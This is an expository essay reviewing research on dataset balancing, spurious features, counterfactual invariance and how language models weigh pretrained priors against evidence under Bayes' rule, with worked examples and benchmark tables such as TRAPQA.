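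One way to balance a dataset is to make small edits to existing examples and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues work out how often such an edit should change the label. If a share p of the examples containing a word were positive, and edits that keep the word change the label with probability s, the positive share among the edited examples is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. If p was 2/3 and every edit changes the label, the new share is 1/3, which is just as biased in the opposite direction. If half the edits change the label, the new share is 1/2.

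This calculation assumes that the choice of words to edit is unrelated to whether the answer changes. Gardner and colleagues consider that unrealistic for human editors, but two existing datasets fit the calculation fairly well. In a set of yes-or-no questions, 43% of the edits involving a typical word changed the answer, and nearly all the artefacts had disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, where every edit changed the answer, the edited texts looked no better balanced than the originals.

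### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the reasoning of Gardner and colleagues does not stop at single words. If context can reverse the meaning of "good", it can also reverse the meaning of "very good". They give a miniature training set to illustrate this:

| Phrase | Sentiment | "not" present? | "bad" present? | XOR |
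|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| very bad | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not good | negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not bad | positive | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can get all four phrases right by learning how "not" changes the meaning of a phrase, or by memorising the four word pairs. If it memorises the pairs, it will label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labelling "good" on its own.

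Balancing pairs of words too would destroy what the model was supposed to learn. As the last column shows, the phrases follow the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In XOR, which is Schwartz and Stanovsky's second example, each input alone is uninformative, but the two together determine the result. Balancing the pairs would mean adding each pair again with the opposite answer, so each of the four combinations would be positive half the time. In longer texts, combinations of three or more words could still be informative, but they can be balanced in the same way. If the longest text has n words and every combination of up to n words is balanced, there is nothing left to learn.

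Nobody had proposed balancing every combination of words. Gardner and colleagues balanced only single words and admitted that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. The XOR argument shows that it has to be arbitrary, because the reason for balancing single words also applies to pairs and then to larger combinations, until the task is unlearnable. The argument does not show that balancing single words is useless. Schwartz and Stanovsky say that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the bad correlations and keep enough of the good ones.

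Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which researchers filter out the test items that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the rest. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge filtered this way, scores rose from 47% to 93% within a couple of years. They suspect that the larger models learned subtler correlations. The scores alone can't establish this, because they would also rise if the models had become better at the task.

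Serrano and colleagues, two of whom had worked on *Competency Problems*, tried the intermediate option. They weighted the training examples to balance thousands of common words at once, so that, as far as possible, each word appeared equally often with every answer. They used two inference datasets, SNLI and QNLI, and QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. The table shows the average distance from balance, where 0 is perfect.

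| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reweighting made single words more balanced and pairs less so, as Schwartz and Stanovsky would have expected. Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, on the reweighted data. On SNLI and QQP, it was still much more accurate when a word came with its usual answer than when it did not, a gap far too large to be chance. The examples with unusual answers are also fewer, less varied and sometimes of lower quality, which may explain part of the gap.

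To test whether the bias came from pretraining rather than the datasets, Serrano and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, and all of these were biased too. On QNLI, the networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias, while RoBERTa trained on the reweighted data did not. So pretraining was not the only source of the bias, and on QNLI it may have reduced it, although the two kinds of network also differed in design.

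All of this assumes a dataset that researchers can inspect and reweight. With a pretrained prior, they often can't confirm where a behavior came from. For example, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies could confirm whether these models were trained on the dataset suspected of causing the problem.

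### Who is the president?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that complete balancing would be a mistake even if it were possible. This argument concerns knowledge of the world rather than artefacts, and their example is the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" In 2022, when they wrote, the sensible answer was Joe Biden. If the conversation is about 2019, the answer is Donald Trump, and if it is about the first season of the TV series *The West Wing*, the answer is Josiah Bartlet. Without such context, a listener should assume that the question is about the real country at the present time.

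They argue that understanding language nearly always involves such assumptions. They cite an estimate that a text states only about 12% of the information it conveys. Readers have to fill in the rest by working out the most probable context, so they need expectations about what is usually true. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and elephants are usually taller than zebras. Because both statements have exceptions, someone strictly balancing a dataset would treat them as spurious correlations and add unhappy recipients and enormous zebras until the correlations disappeared. A model trained only on such data would make no mistakes about the enormous zebra, but it would have no basis for judging which animal is taller when the text doesn't say.

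Schwartz and Stanovsky consider the reply that a dataset could balance out the bare fact that Biden is president and keep the more precise fact that he was president in 2022. They point out that people tend to leave the year unsaid. Their example now supports both sides. In 2026 the default answer is Donald Trump, so a model that learned its default in 2022 would get the question wrong. But it would be wrong because it lacked newer information, which balancing the names of presidents would not have supplied.

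The two positions disagree less than it seems. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a model can combine words correctly, while Schwartz and Stanovsky are mostly concerned with what a model should have learned by the time people use it. Training on ordinary text, where "amazing" is mostly positive and the president is a particular person, is compatible with testing on balanced items. Gardner and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that balanced data is needed for evaluation and "(presumably)" for training. The real disagreement is over training, and for pretrained priors the argument from defaults seems to me stronger than the argument from competence, because a reader who could combine words perfectly but had no default expectations still couldn't answer the question about the president.

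Having a default doesn't justify using it everywhere. If a user asks who was president in 2019 and the model names the current president, it has ignored the year in the question. Real regularities can also mislead when nothing in the context contradicts them. Schwartz and Stanovsky mention that people often take Istanbul for the capital of Turkey because a country's largest city is often its capital. They also think a model should not fall back on social stereotypes, even when the context is missing.

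Their alternative to balancing is to let models abstain or ask a question when the input doesn't settle the answer. They gave the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" to a version of RoBERTa trained to classify film reviews. A reader can't tell whether the surprise was pleasant. The model, which had to choose between positive and negative, answered positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for finding influential words all identified "great" or "surprise". They acknowledge that one example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does illustrate how a model can be more confident than a prior warrants. If 70% of reviews containing these words were positive, the model should have been about 70% sure.

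The proposal that a model should abstain when it lacks context, instead of using its default assumptions, fits awkwardly with the paper's argument about the president, where falling back on a default is a central ability. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge the tension and describe recognising when an educated guess is reasonable as an open research question. The decision must also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone who asks for the president's name would find it tiresome to be asked which year they mean, but a doctor with an ambiguous note would prefer a clarifying question to a guess.

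### Pizza, sushi and counterfactual invariance

So far both sides have treated a correlation as a matter of counting. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Jacob Eisenstein separates two questions that counting runs together: whether a word tells you something about the answer, and whether changing the word would change the answer. If changing it never would, the answer is *counterfactually invariant* to that word. (Veitch and colleagues ask models to have the same invariance.)

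He imagines reviews of the form "the pizza was delicious", in which pizza tends to get good reviews and sushi bad ones. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this tendency. A review is about pizza and positive with probability (1 + α)/4, and the same goes for sushi and negative. The other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, the reviews divide like this:

| | Positive | Negative |
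|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 40% | 10% |
| Sushi | 10% | 40% |

A review that mentions pizza is therefore positive 80% of the time. The food helps predict whether a review is positive, even though replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review just as positive. Eisenstein wants to remove this sort of correlation because another group of reviewers might easily prefer sushi.

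Conversely, data can pass the test of Gardner and colleagues even though the answer depends on two words together. Suppose that half of positive reviews say something like "was great" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of negative reviews say "was disappointing" and half "wasn't great". As in XOR, neither "wasn't" nor "great" is informative by itself, so the data would pass. Yet changing either word of the phrase turns a positive review into a negative one.

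Real writers do not negate half of their sentences. If they negated only one in ten, in positive and negative reviews alike, 90% of the reviews containing "great" would be positive. "Great" would then be a spurious feature by the standard of *Competency Problems*, but Eisenstein replies that no reasonable definition of bias covers this case. Perfect balance requires the food to be unrelated to the verdict and exactly half of the sentences in both kinds of review to be negated. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and data that meets all of them becomes vanishingly rare.

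Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge, because word counts don't show which words would change the answer. Someone has to know that the name of a dish doesn't change the verdict on it and that "wasn't" does. Even with that knowledge, his framework doesn't settle every case. It treats "wasn't" and "great" alike, although many researchers started worrying about spurious correlations because models were relying on negation words.

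His conclusion seems to hold in practice. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which texts people prefer without relying on spurious features such as the time of day a text was posted. They checked whether each feature reflected something outside the text and whether it was correlated with other features, but they also had a language model judge whether the feature was any indication of quality.

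It can also be hard to say what the changed text would look like, though some edits, such as "pizza" to "sushi", are easy. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) discusses a program that reads doctors' notes from several hospitals, which differ in how common a disease is and in how their notes are written. Testing for invariance would require the note that a different hospital would have written about the same patient with the same diagnosis. Nobody can observe that note, so a tester has to construct it and assume that nothing medically relevant has changed.

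Eisenstein's most useful example for pretrained priors, which he mentions only briefly, is that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the names of the actors but not independent of them. Someone who knows that an actor usually makes good films can reasonably expect a positive review before reading it. Once they have read that the film was dull from beginning to end, changing the actor's name should not affect their judgment of the review's sentiment. Using this kind of prior to form an expectation is legitimate, but letting it change the reading of a clear text is a shortcut.

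Because of the same distinction, testing for world knowledge also requires world knowledge. Adding "in 2019" should change the answer to a question about the president but not to one about the capital of France. A tester knows this only from knowing that presidents change more often than capitals.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues offer a way to describe features such as "not", which Eisenstein's framework leaves on the same footing as any other word that affects the answer. They borrow two quantities from the study of causation:

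- The *probability of necessity* applies to texts that have both the feature and the answer in question. It is the probability that the answer would change if something else that fits the context took the feature's place.
- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to texts that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the answer.

The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are both averages over many contexts. A director's name scores low on both for a positive review, so it is irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency. Removing it from a sentence such as "the difference will not grow" usually removes the contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious because neither is enough to determine the answer.

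Word overlap between two sentences is the same kind of feature as "not". "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". In the second sentence, replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked" or "doctor" with "guard" removes the implication, while replacing "the actor" with "an actor" preserves it. Most changes to the shared words change the answer, so the overlap is usually necessary. It is not sufficient, because a sentence can reuse another's words without following from it.

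This makes it difficult to test whether a model relies too much on overlap. A tester can swap one director's name for another and check that the model's answer stays the same, but changing a necessary feature should change the answer. The tester therefore has to hold the overlap fixed and alter something else, and the model may then fail because of that other change. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this with two older models and two sets of high-overlap sentence pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. One set came from HANS, a test designed in 2019 to catch models that rely on overlap, and the other from MNLI, the ordinary inference dataset used to train the models.

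| Model | HANS | MNLI pairs with high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

A reader would conclude from the first column that RoBERTa-large depended heavily on overlap, and from the second that it hardly did. At least part of the gap may come from unfamiliar grammar, because the HANS items use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not imply that they did. The models are long out of date, but any model can score low on a specially built test either because it relies on a shortcut or because the grammar is unfamiliar.

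Remedies also work differently on the two sorts of feature. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some examples, balanced the answers, and trained RoBERTa-large only on the examples with the punctuation. The model did about equally well on examples without it. When they did the same with overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap and answer had been unrelated in training. The low-overlap pairs required other knowledge, such as the fact that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. Erasing information about overlap from the model's internal representation also made its answers much worse, whereas erasing information about the punctuation did little harm.

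The two probabilities describe features of a text. A prior is not part of the text, but many default answers depend on a feature that is. In the question about walking or driving, the default is to walk if the distance is short. Suppose driving is right for 100 long journeys. In 95 of them the only reason is the distance, while in the other five the car itself has to get there. Changing the distance to 50 metres would make walking right in 95 cases, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.95. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 minus this number, so the short distance is only slightly spurious. Yet a model that uses only the distance will get every car wash question wrong. A model can do well on average and still fail on every case in a recognisable group, and making it ignore distance would fix those five answers but ruin the other 95.

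### Removing a shortcut from a finished model

People who work with a pretrained model usually can't retrain it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) studies how they can remove shortcuts without retraining. In one of its tasks, a model has to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the prompt ends with the user's opinion of the solution, which is the shortcut. The paper's method, *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, makes a copy of the prompt for each possible opinion, runs the model on every copy and takes a weighted average of its answers. If the weights don't depend on the user's original opinion, the result doesn't depend on it either.

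The weights are hard to choose. Matton and colleagues prove that the most accurate predictor that ignores the opinion is one of these averages. The right weight for an opinion is its probability in the training data, given the content of the solution. A user who has only the model and some unlabelled prompts can't in general work out this probability.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that there are just two opinions, and that a model gives a solution an 88% chance of being correct if the user approves of it and 12% if the user doubts it. In the setting that Matton and colleagues assume, any of the following training sets would have produced a model with exactly these answers:

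| Correct solutions with approval | Wrong solutions with approval | Chance that this solution is correct, ignoring the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 98.2% | 50% | 79% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 21% |

In the second training set, approval was so common that it meant little, so doubt shifts the model's estimate much more than approval does. In the third, doubt was the common opinion and approval has the larger effect. An equal average gives 50% in all three cases, which is right only in the first. Its probabilities can therefore be wrong, but it still ranks solutions correctly because the same opinion shifts the model's odds by the same factor for every solution.

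If the model's probabilities for whole texts match its training data, and the edits change only the opinion, those probabilities give the weights. This is most plausible when the model was trained on the full text of the prompts as well as the answers. Matton and colleagues devised checks for when to trust these weights, and they use equal weights otherwise.

They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on prompts in which the opinions mostly contradicted the truth. Without extra training, the models had an average AUC of 0.11, where guessing would score 0.5. Averaging over the opinions with equal weights raised this to 0.61. The models had been deferring to the user almost completely, and when they couldn't, they graded the solutions only slightly better than guessing. Because these models are small, their poor grading is little evidence of how well stronger models would do.

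The method needs someone to name the shortcut and list its possible values, which is the domain knowledge that Eisenstein asked for. It also leaves part of the prior in place. The ideal predictor in the proof still uses the share of training solutions that were correct, because Matton and colleagues assume that this base rate stays the same and only the link between correctness and opinions changes. If the base rate changes, averaging over the opinions won't correct for it. The question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" contains no opinion to edit, since the default answer comes from the pretraining text as a whole.

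## Base rates and evidence under Bayes' rule

If a question about the president says that the year is 2022, a model should drop its default answer. Often, though, context only makes one answer more likely, and the model has to weigh its default against the evidence. Bayes' rule specifies how to weigh them, so it also shows when good reasoning needs the prior and when relying on it is a mistake.

### Two diagnoses

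Suppose that 90% of the patients who come to a clinic with a certain complaint have a common illness and the other 10% have a rare one. One patient's test result is four times as likely with the rare illness as with the common one. The prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the common illness, and dividing by 4 to account for the test result gives odds of 9 to 4. The result is evidence for the rare illness, but the common illness is still the more probable diagnosis, with a probability of 9/13, or about 69%.

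If the result is 100 times as likely with the rare illness, the odds of the common illness against the rare one become 9 to 100, and the probability of the common illness falls to 8%. If the result never occurs with the common illness, the probability of that illness falls to zero, however common it was at the start. The table adds a second doctor, who considers the two illnesses equally likely before the test.

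| How much likelier the result is with the rare illness | Common illness, starting from 90% | Common illness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 90% | 50% |
| 4 times | 69% | 20% |
| 9 times | 50% | 10% |
| 100 times | 8% | 1% |
| It occurs only with the rare illness | 0% | 0% |

The gap between the two doctors shows how much the prior matters. It is 40 percentage points without evidence, 49 with weak evidence, 7 with strong evidence and zero when the evidence is decisive. So a prior's influence should shrink as evidence accumulates, although a little evidence can increase it at first. In logarithms the rule is a sum:

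log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior contributes the same amount in every row, and strong evidence outweighs it.

A model that always names the common illness gets the first two rows right. A tester can catch it by looking for the point where the answer switches, which should be at a likelihood ratio of 9. A model that switches at 3 gives the base rate too little weight, and one that holds out until 50 gives it too much. (What to do about the patient is a separate question. A doctor may well treat a deadly illness that has a probability of 31%.)

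### When a base rate is the right one

The calculation assumes the 90% rate, but every patient belongs to many groups with different rates. Suppose that 40% of the patients who have recently travelled abroad have the rare illness. For a traveller, the same test result lowers the probability of the common illness to 27% instead of 69%. The narrower group is usually the better *reference class* (the group whose rate serves as the prior), because it uses more of what the doctor knows about the patient. But if the clinic has seen only ten travellers, the 40% rate is unreliable. No formula settles this trade-off, so someone has to judge which characteristics matter.

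A base rate must come from a population like the one it is applied to. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, rates differed so much between hospitals that a doctor who applied one hospital's rate at another would be badly wrong. The problem is severe for pretrained priors because they come from a population of texts that nobody has described, and users rarely say which population a question is about.

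A reasoner also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the clinic accepts only patients who already have the test result that favours the rare illness by 4 to 1, 69% of the patients in its records will have the common illness. A doctor who starts from 69% and applies the test result again gets odds of 9 to 16 for the common illness, or 36%, and changes the diagnosis without learning anything new.

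With language models, it is easy to double count by asking the same question several times. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models to estimate how strongly various features affect an outcome such as a house price. The errors in separate answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, even between models from different companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. A standard formula shows why. If each answer's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K answers has the error variance

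s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / K]

If 20 answers each have variance s² and every pair has a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their average is about 0.95 s². Someone who assumed the answers were independent would expect 0.05 s², and would report a typical error less than a quarter of the real one.

Zou and Liu attribute much of the shared error to another kind of overlap. The models tended to give each feature's effect on its own, but the analysis needed its effect with the other features held fixed. If larger houses tend to have more bathrooms, adding the separate effects of size and bathrooms counts part of the value of size twice.

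### The opposite error

People can also give a base rate too little weight, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) had volunteers read short personality sketches of people supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100. One set of volunteers was told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other set was told the reverse. For any sketch, the odds that it describes an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first case, since (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.4, but the two sets of volunteers gave nearly the same probabilities. Both answered about 50% even for a sketch that gave no clue to the person's profession, although people who saw no sketch used the base rate correctly.

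Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had overstated this result. In most experiments, people gave base rates some weight, and more when they had learned the rates from experience or could think of them as counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) had found that far more people reason correctly from counts. In the clinic example, 900 of 1,000 patients have the common illness and 100 have the rare one. If 180 of the 900 and 80 of the 100 have the test result, it is fairly easy to see that 180 of the 260 patients with the result, again 69%, have the common illness.

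Koehler also questions the standard itself. A departure from Bayes' rule is an error only if the rule's assumptions hold, and outside the laboratory base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date. A volunteer who doubts that the sketches came from a random draw has a reason to discount the 70%. Likewise, before a tester counts a language model's answer as neglect, the prompt has to specify which population the case comes from and how it was selected.

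Language models can ignore prior probabilities entirely. *DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on teaching mathematics to small models, gives an example in which a model compares only the likelihoods. A stronger model then writes a practice question with more extreme priors, which makes the mistake easier to see. In the clinic example, ignoring a prior of 90% gives 20% instead of 69%. With a prior of 99%, the correct answer would be 96%, but ignoring the prior would still give 20%.

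The frequency of the error is harder to establish. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured biased judgement in three models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini. Adding a trigger for bias to a question moved the answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100%, but that average combines base-rate questions with others, such as those about sunk costs. One of the study's prompts for removing bias could also cause base-rate neglect, because it included the advice that earlier examples of similar situations do not reliably predict future performance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models used base rates quite accurately in their own reasoning, at least when the rates were stated.

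### Coin flips

A coin is a convenient test because the correct calculation is simple. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 variants of an unfinished sentence about a coin flip and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. Models that were only pretrained gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, and mostly still did when the prompt specified a different rate of heads, such as 20%. Instruction-trained models adjusted more to the stated rate, particularly when it was 0% or 100%.

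This failure is both neglect of the base rate in the prompt and overreliance on the pretrained prior. The prior probably reflects how often the words appear in text more than how coins land. Some of the models have a single token for "heads" but need two for "tails", which suggests that "tails" was less frequent in the text used to build their vocabulary.

The models did better when the prompt contained a series of actual flips. In the standard Bayesian calculation, the prior works like a number of imaginary flips, with α heads and β tails. After k heads in n real flips, the estimated probability of heads is

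(α + k) / (α + β + n)

A reasoner who starts with seven imaginary heads and three imaginary tails begins by estimating a 70% chance of heads. After ten flips with two heads, the estimate is 9/20, or 45%, and after 100 flips with 20 heads it is 27/110, or about 25%. The models' estimates changed in broadly the same way. Three flips brought them considerably closer to the true rate, but they had not reached it after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error came from bad priors rather than bad updating.

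The models departed from Bayes' rule in one systematic way. In a series where the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, they behaved as if they shrank all their earlier counts a little before adding each new flip. If the shrinking factor were 0.95, for example, the counts would never add up to more than 20 flips. This discounting makes sense when a coin's bias can change, but it discards useful evidence if the bias is fixed.

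"Roughly Bayesian" is also a loose standard. Someone who now gives heads a probability of 60% but expects to give it 65% after the next flip, whichever way the coin lands, should already give it 65%. Bayesian beliefs therefore have the *martingale property*, meaning the expected future belief equals the present one. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models violated this property on coin-like data.

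### What reasoning changes

The coin-flip models had at most about 12 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal compared older and newer models with and without reasoning in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

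In one test, a model had to identify a protein from a series of measurements. A program invented the protein classes, the experiments and all the probabilities for each new problem, and the model received a prior. Because the classes were fictional, the model had no default answer from pretraining. The results therefore show that reasoning models can combine a given prior with evidence, but not whether they pick a sensible prior when none is given or give up a strong pretrained prior when they should.

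The cipher experiments of McCoy and colleagues are relevant to whether a model gives up a prior that should have no influence. A later version of that work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and eleven tasks. GPT-4 correctly reversed a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy fell from 83% to 2%.

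The errors seem to come from a prior. One coded message said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". On messages of this kind, GPT-4 and its predecessor produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of ten letters, which is also rare, GPT-4 once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. In terms of the clinic example, the coded message was like a test result that the model could barely read, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the model fell back on the prior.

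Working letter by letter improves accuracy, as we would expect if the trouble lies in reading the evidence. But *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was when it worked step by step. The same was true of o1. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Each written step is generated text, which tends towards the probable, and a model that chooses between several lines of reasoning may prefer the one with the more plausible conclusion. One task can also remain harder than another even when the model makes almost no errors on either. When o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, it was right 99.9% of the time instead of 100%, but it used far more tokens.

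These o1 results from 2024 appear to be the latest direct measurements of the effect. The 2026 reasoning models are much stronger and may show little or no effect on tasks this simple. But reasoning does not always improve performance. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how far models could count reliably. Reasoning raised this limit by 64% and 113% in two models, left it unchanged in two others, and lowered it by 40% in one that kept recounting until it ran out of space. Reasoning also has to come before the answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a study of the car wash question, points out that a model forced to state its conclusion first commits to it before doing the relevant work.

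### Inferring a prior from behaviour

Asking a model about its prior does not reliably reveal it. Psychologists have long inferred people's priors from their judgements instead, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers used the same method to recover GPT-4's implicit expectations about how long things last.

Behaviour reflects the prior and the evidence together, which makes the prior hard to infer. A doctor who puts the probability of the common illness at 69% may have started at 90% and seen a result that favoured the rare one by 4 to 1, or may have started at 69% and seen no evidence. *PriorProbe* (2026), a study of how people recognise facial expressions, describes this as a central limitation of inferring priors from behaviour.

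Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, get around it by choosing prompts that contain no evidence. They use the logarithmic form of Bayes' rule,

y = u + δ + noise

where y is the log odds that the model gives to an answer, u is the prior, which is the same for all prompts, and δ is the evidence in a particular prompt. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. A random string favours no shift, so δ is zero and the average of y reveals u. All three models had clear favourites. One version of Google's Gemma 3 concentrated on a single small shift, possibly because Julius Caesar's famous cipher used a shift of three.

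They then applied the method to BBQ, a test of social bias, using questions that do not give enough information to answer. The usual score combines how often a model guesses, rather than answering that the information is insufficient, with the direction its guesses lean. The inferred priors separate the two. For example, two models both had high bias scores on questions about age, but one leaned towards the stereotype much more strongly.

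The method depends on δ being zero. It clearly is for random strings, but with written questions, any wording effect shared by all the prompts ends up in u and looks like a prior. The experiments also cover only the top row of the clinic's table. They show which answer a model favours without evidence, but a model with a strong preference may still abandon it as soon as evidence arrives.

### A theory in which the prior wins

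Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how a prior could defeat evidence that a model has in front of it. In their *latent key-task model*, a prompt contains *keys*, which are features that suggest what kind of problem it is, and each key leads to a *task*. In the car wash question, "50 metres" is a key that suggests choosing transport by distance, while "car wash" suggests asking what the errand requires. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a weighted average over all pairs of a key k and a task t:

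P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Each pair also has a prior weight π(k, t), which depends on how often the key occurs in the pretraining text and how often that task goes with it. By definition, the shortcut pair (kₛ, tₛ) has a higher prior weight than the correct pair (k*, t*). The main theorem states that, approximately,

P(yₛ | z) / P(y* | z) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≥ 1

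so the model prefers the shortcut answer yₛ to the correct answer y*.

The proof's most important assumption is that, given the two keys, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative weight, and the same applies to the two tasks. This fixes the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule at 1. A doctor who reasoned this way would keep a 90% estimate whatever the test result. Another assumption makes the second bracket at least 1, and the first bracket exceeds 1 by the definition of a shortcut, so the conclusion follows immediately. The theorem describes what happens if a model gives the evidence no weight, and experiments are needed to find out whether models do that.

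Hu and colleagues say the assumption fits cases where the two keys rarely appeared together in pretraining, so the model never learned how one bears on the other. If the keys did appear together, the model can use the prompt to identify which one matters and may avoid the error. The theory can be tested with the car wash question, which is now widely discussed online. Models trained on newer text should improve more on that question than on equally simple questions that combine unfamiliar keys.

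They also give a more general version, in which the prompt can change the relative weights up to some limit. The shortcut then remains more probable if its prior advantage exceeds that limit. For example, evidence of at most 4 to 1 cannot overturn prior odds of 9 to 1, but evidence of 100 to 1 can. This version is more believable, but it is close to a restatement of Bayes' rule, and what it predicts depends on how large the limit is in real models.

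### What TRAPQA found

To test the theory, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called TRAPQA. One part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the main condition, the model sees only the two names and has to recall the relevant facts. In the other, the prompt includes a profile of each scientist. The table gives the error rates with less and more reasoning (for DeepSeek, without and with it).

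| Model | Names only, less reasoning | Names only, more reasoning | With profiles, less reasoning | With profiles, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 0.17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 3.38% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.50% | 3.15% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 0% | 0% |

Claude made some of the errors despite knowing the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. With less reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. More reasoning reduced that error rate to under 3%. Newer models may do better still.

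The results fit less well with the idea that the prompt leaves the relative weights unchanged. The profiles removed almost all the errors, so the prompt can clearly shift the weights when it contains the facts. Even with names only, every model was right most of the time. The only measurement of anything like a prior, each scientist's fame, also counts against the idea. Hu and colleagues estimated fame from the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia article, and found that the wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. If fame decided the answer, error rates should be higher on those questions. They were lower in all eight settings, and for Claude with less reasoning the rate was 17%, compared with 34% on the other questions.

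One likely reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. If so, fame improves the evidence more than it biases the prior. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that the harmful associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a prize. They may be right, but they did not measure how often such links occur in pretraining text.

The other part of TRAPQA has 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contains the deciding fact. In one, a mechanic is waiting to read a mower's serial number and try a key in its fuel cap, and the model must choose between driving the mower there and walking over without it. Gemini was wrong on 3.6% of these questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model on 36.4%. These errors are stronger evidence that a familiar association can override clear information in the prompt, because the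 models did not need to recall obscure facts. But the obvious answer is always wrong, so a model could answer every question correctly just by rejecting it, much as a model that always answers "drive" gets the car wash question right.

### When the prior is what the user wants

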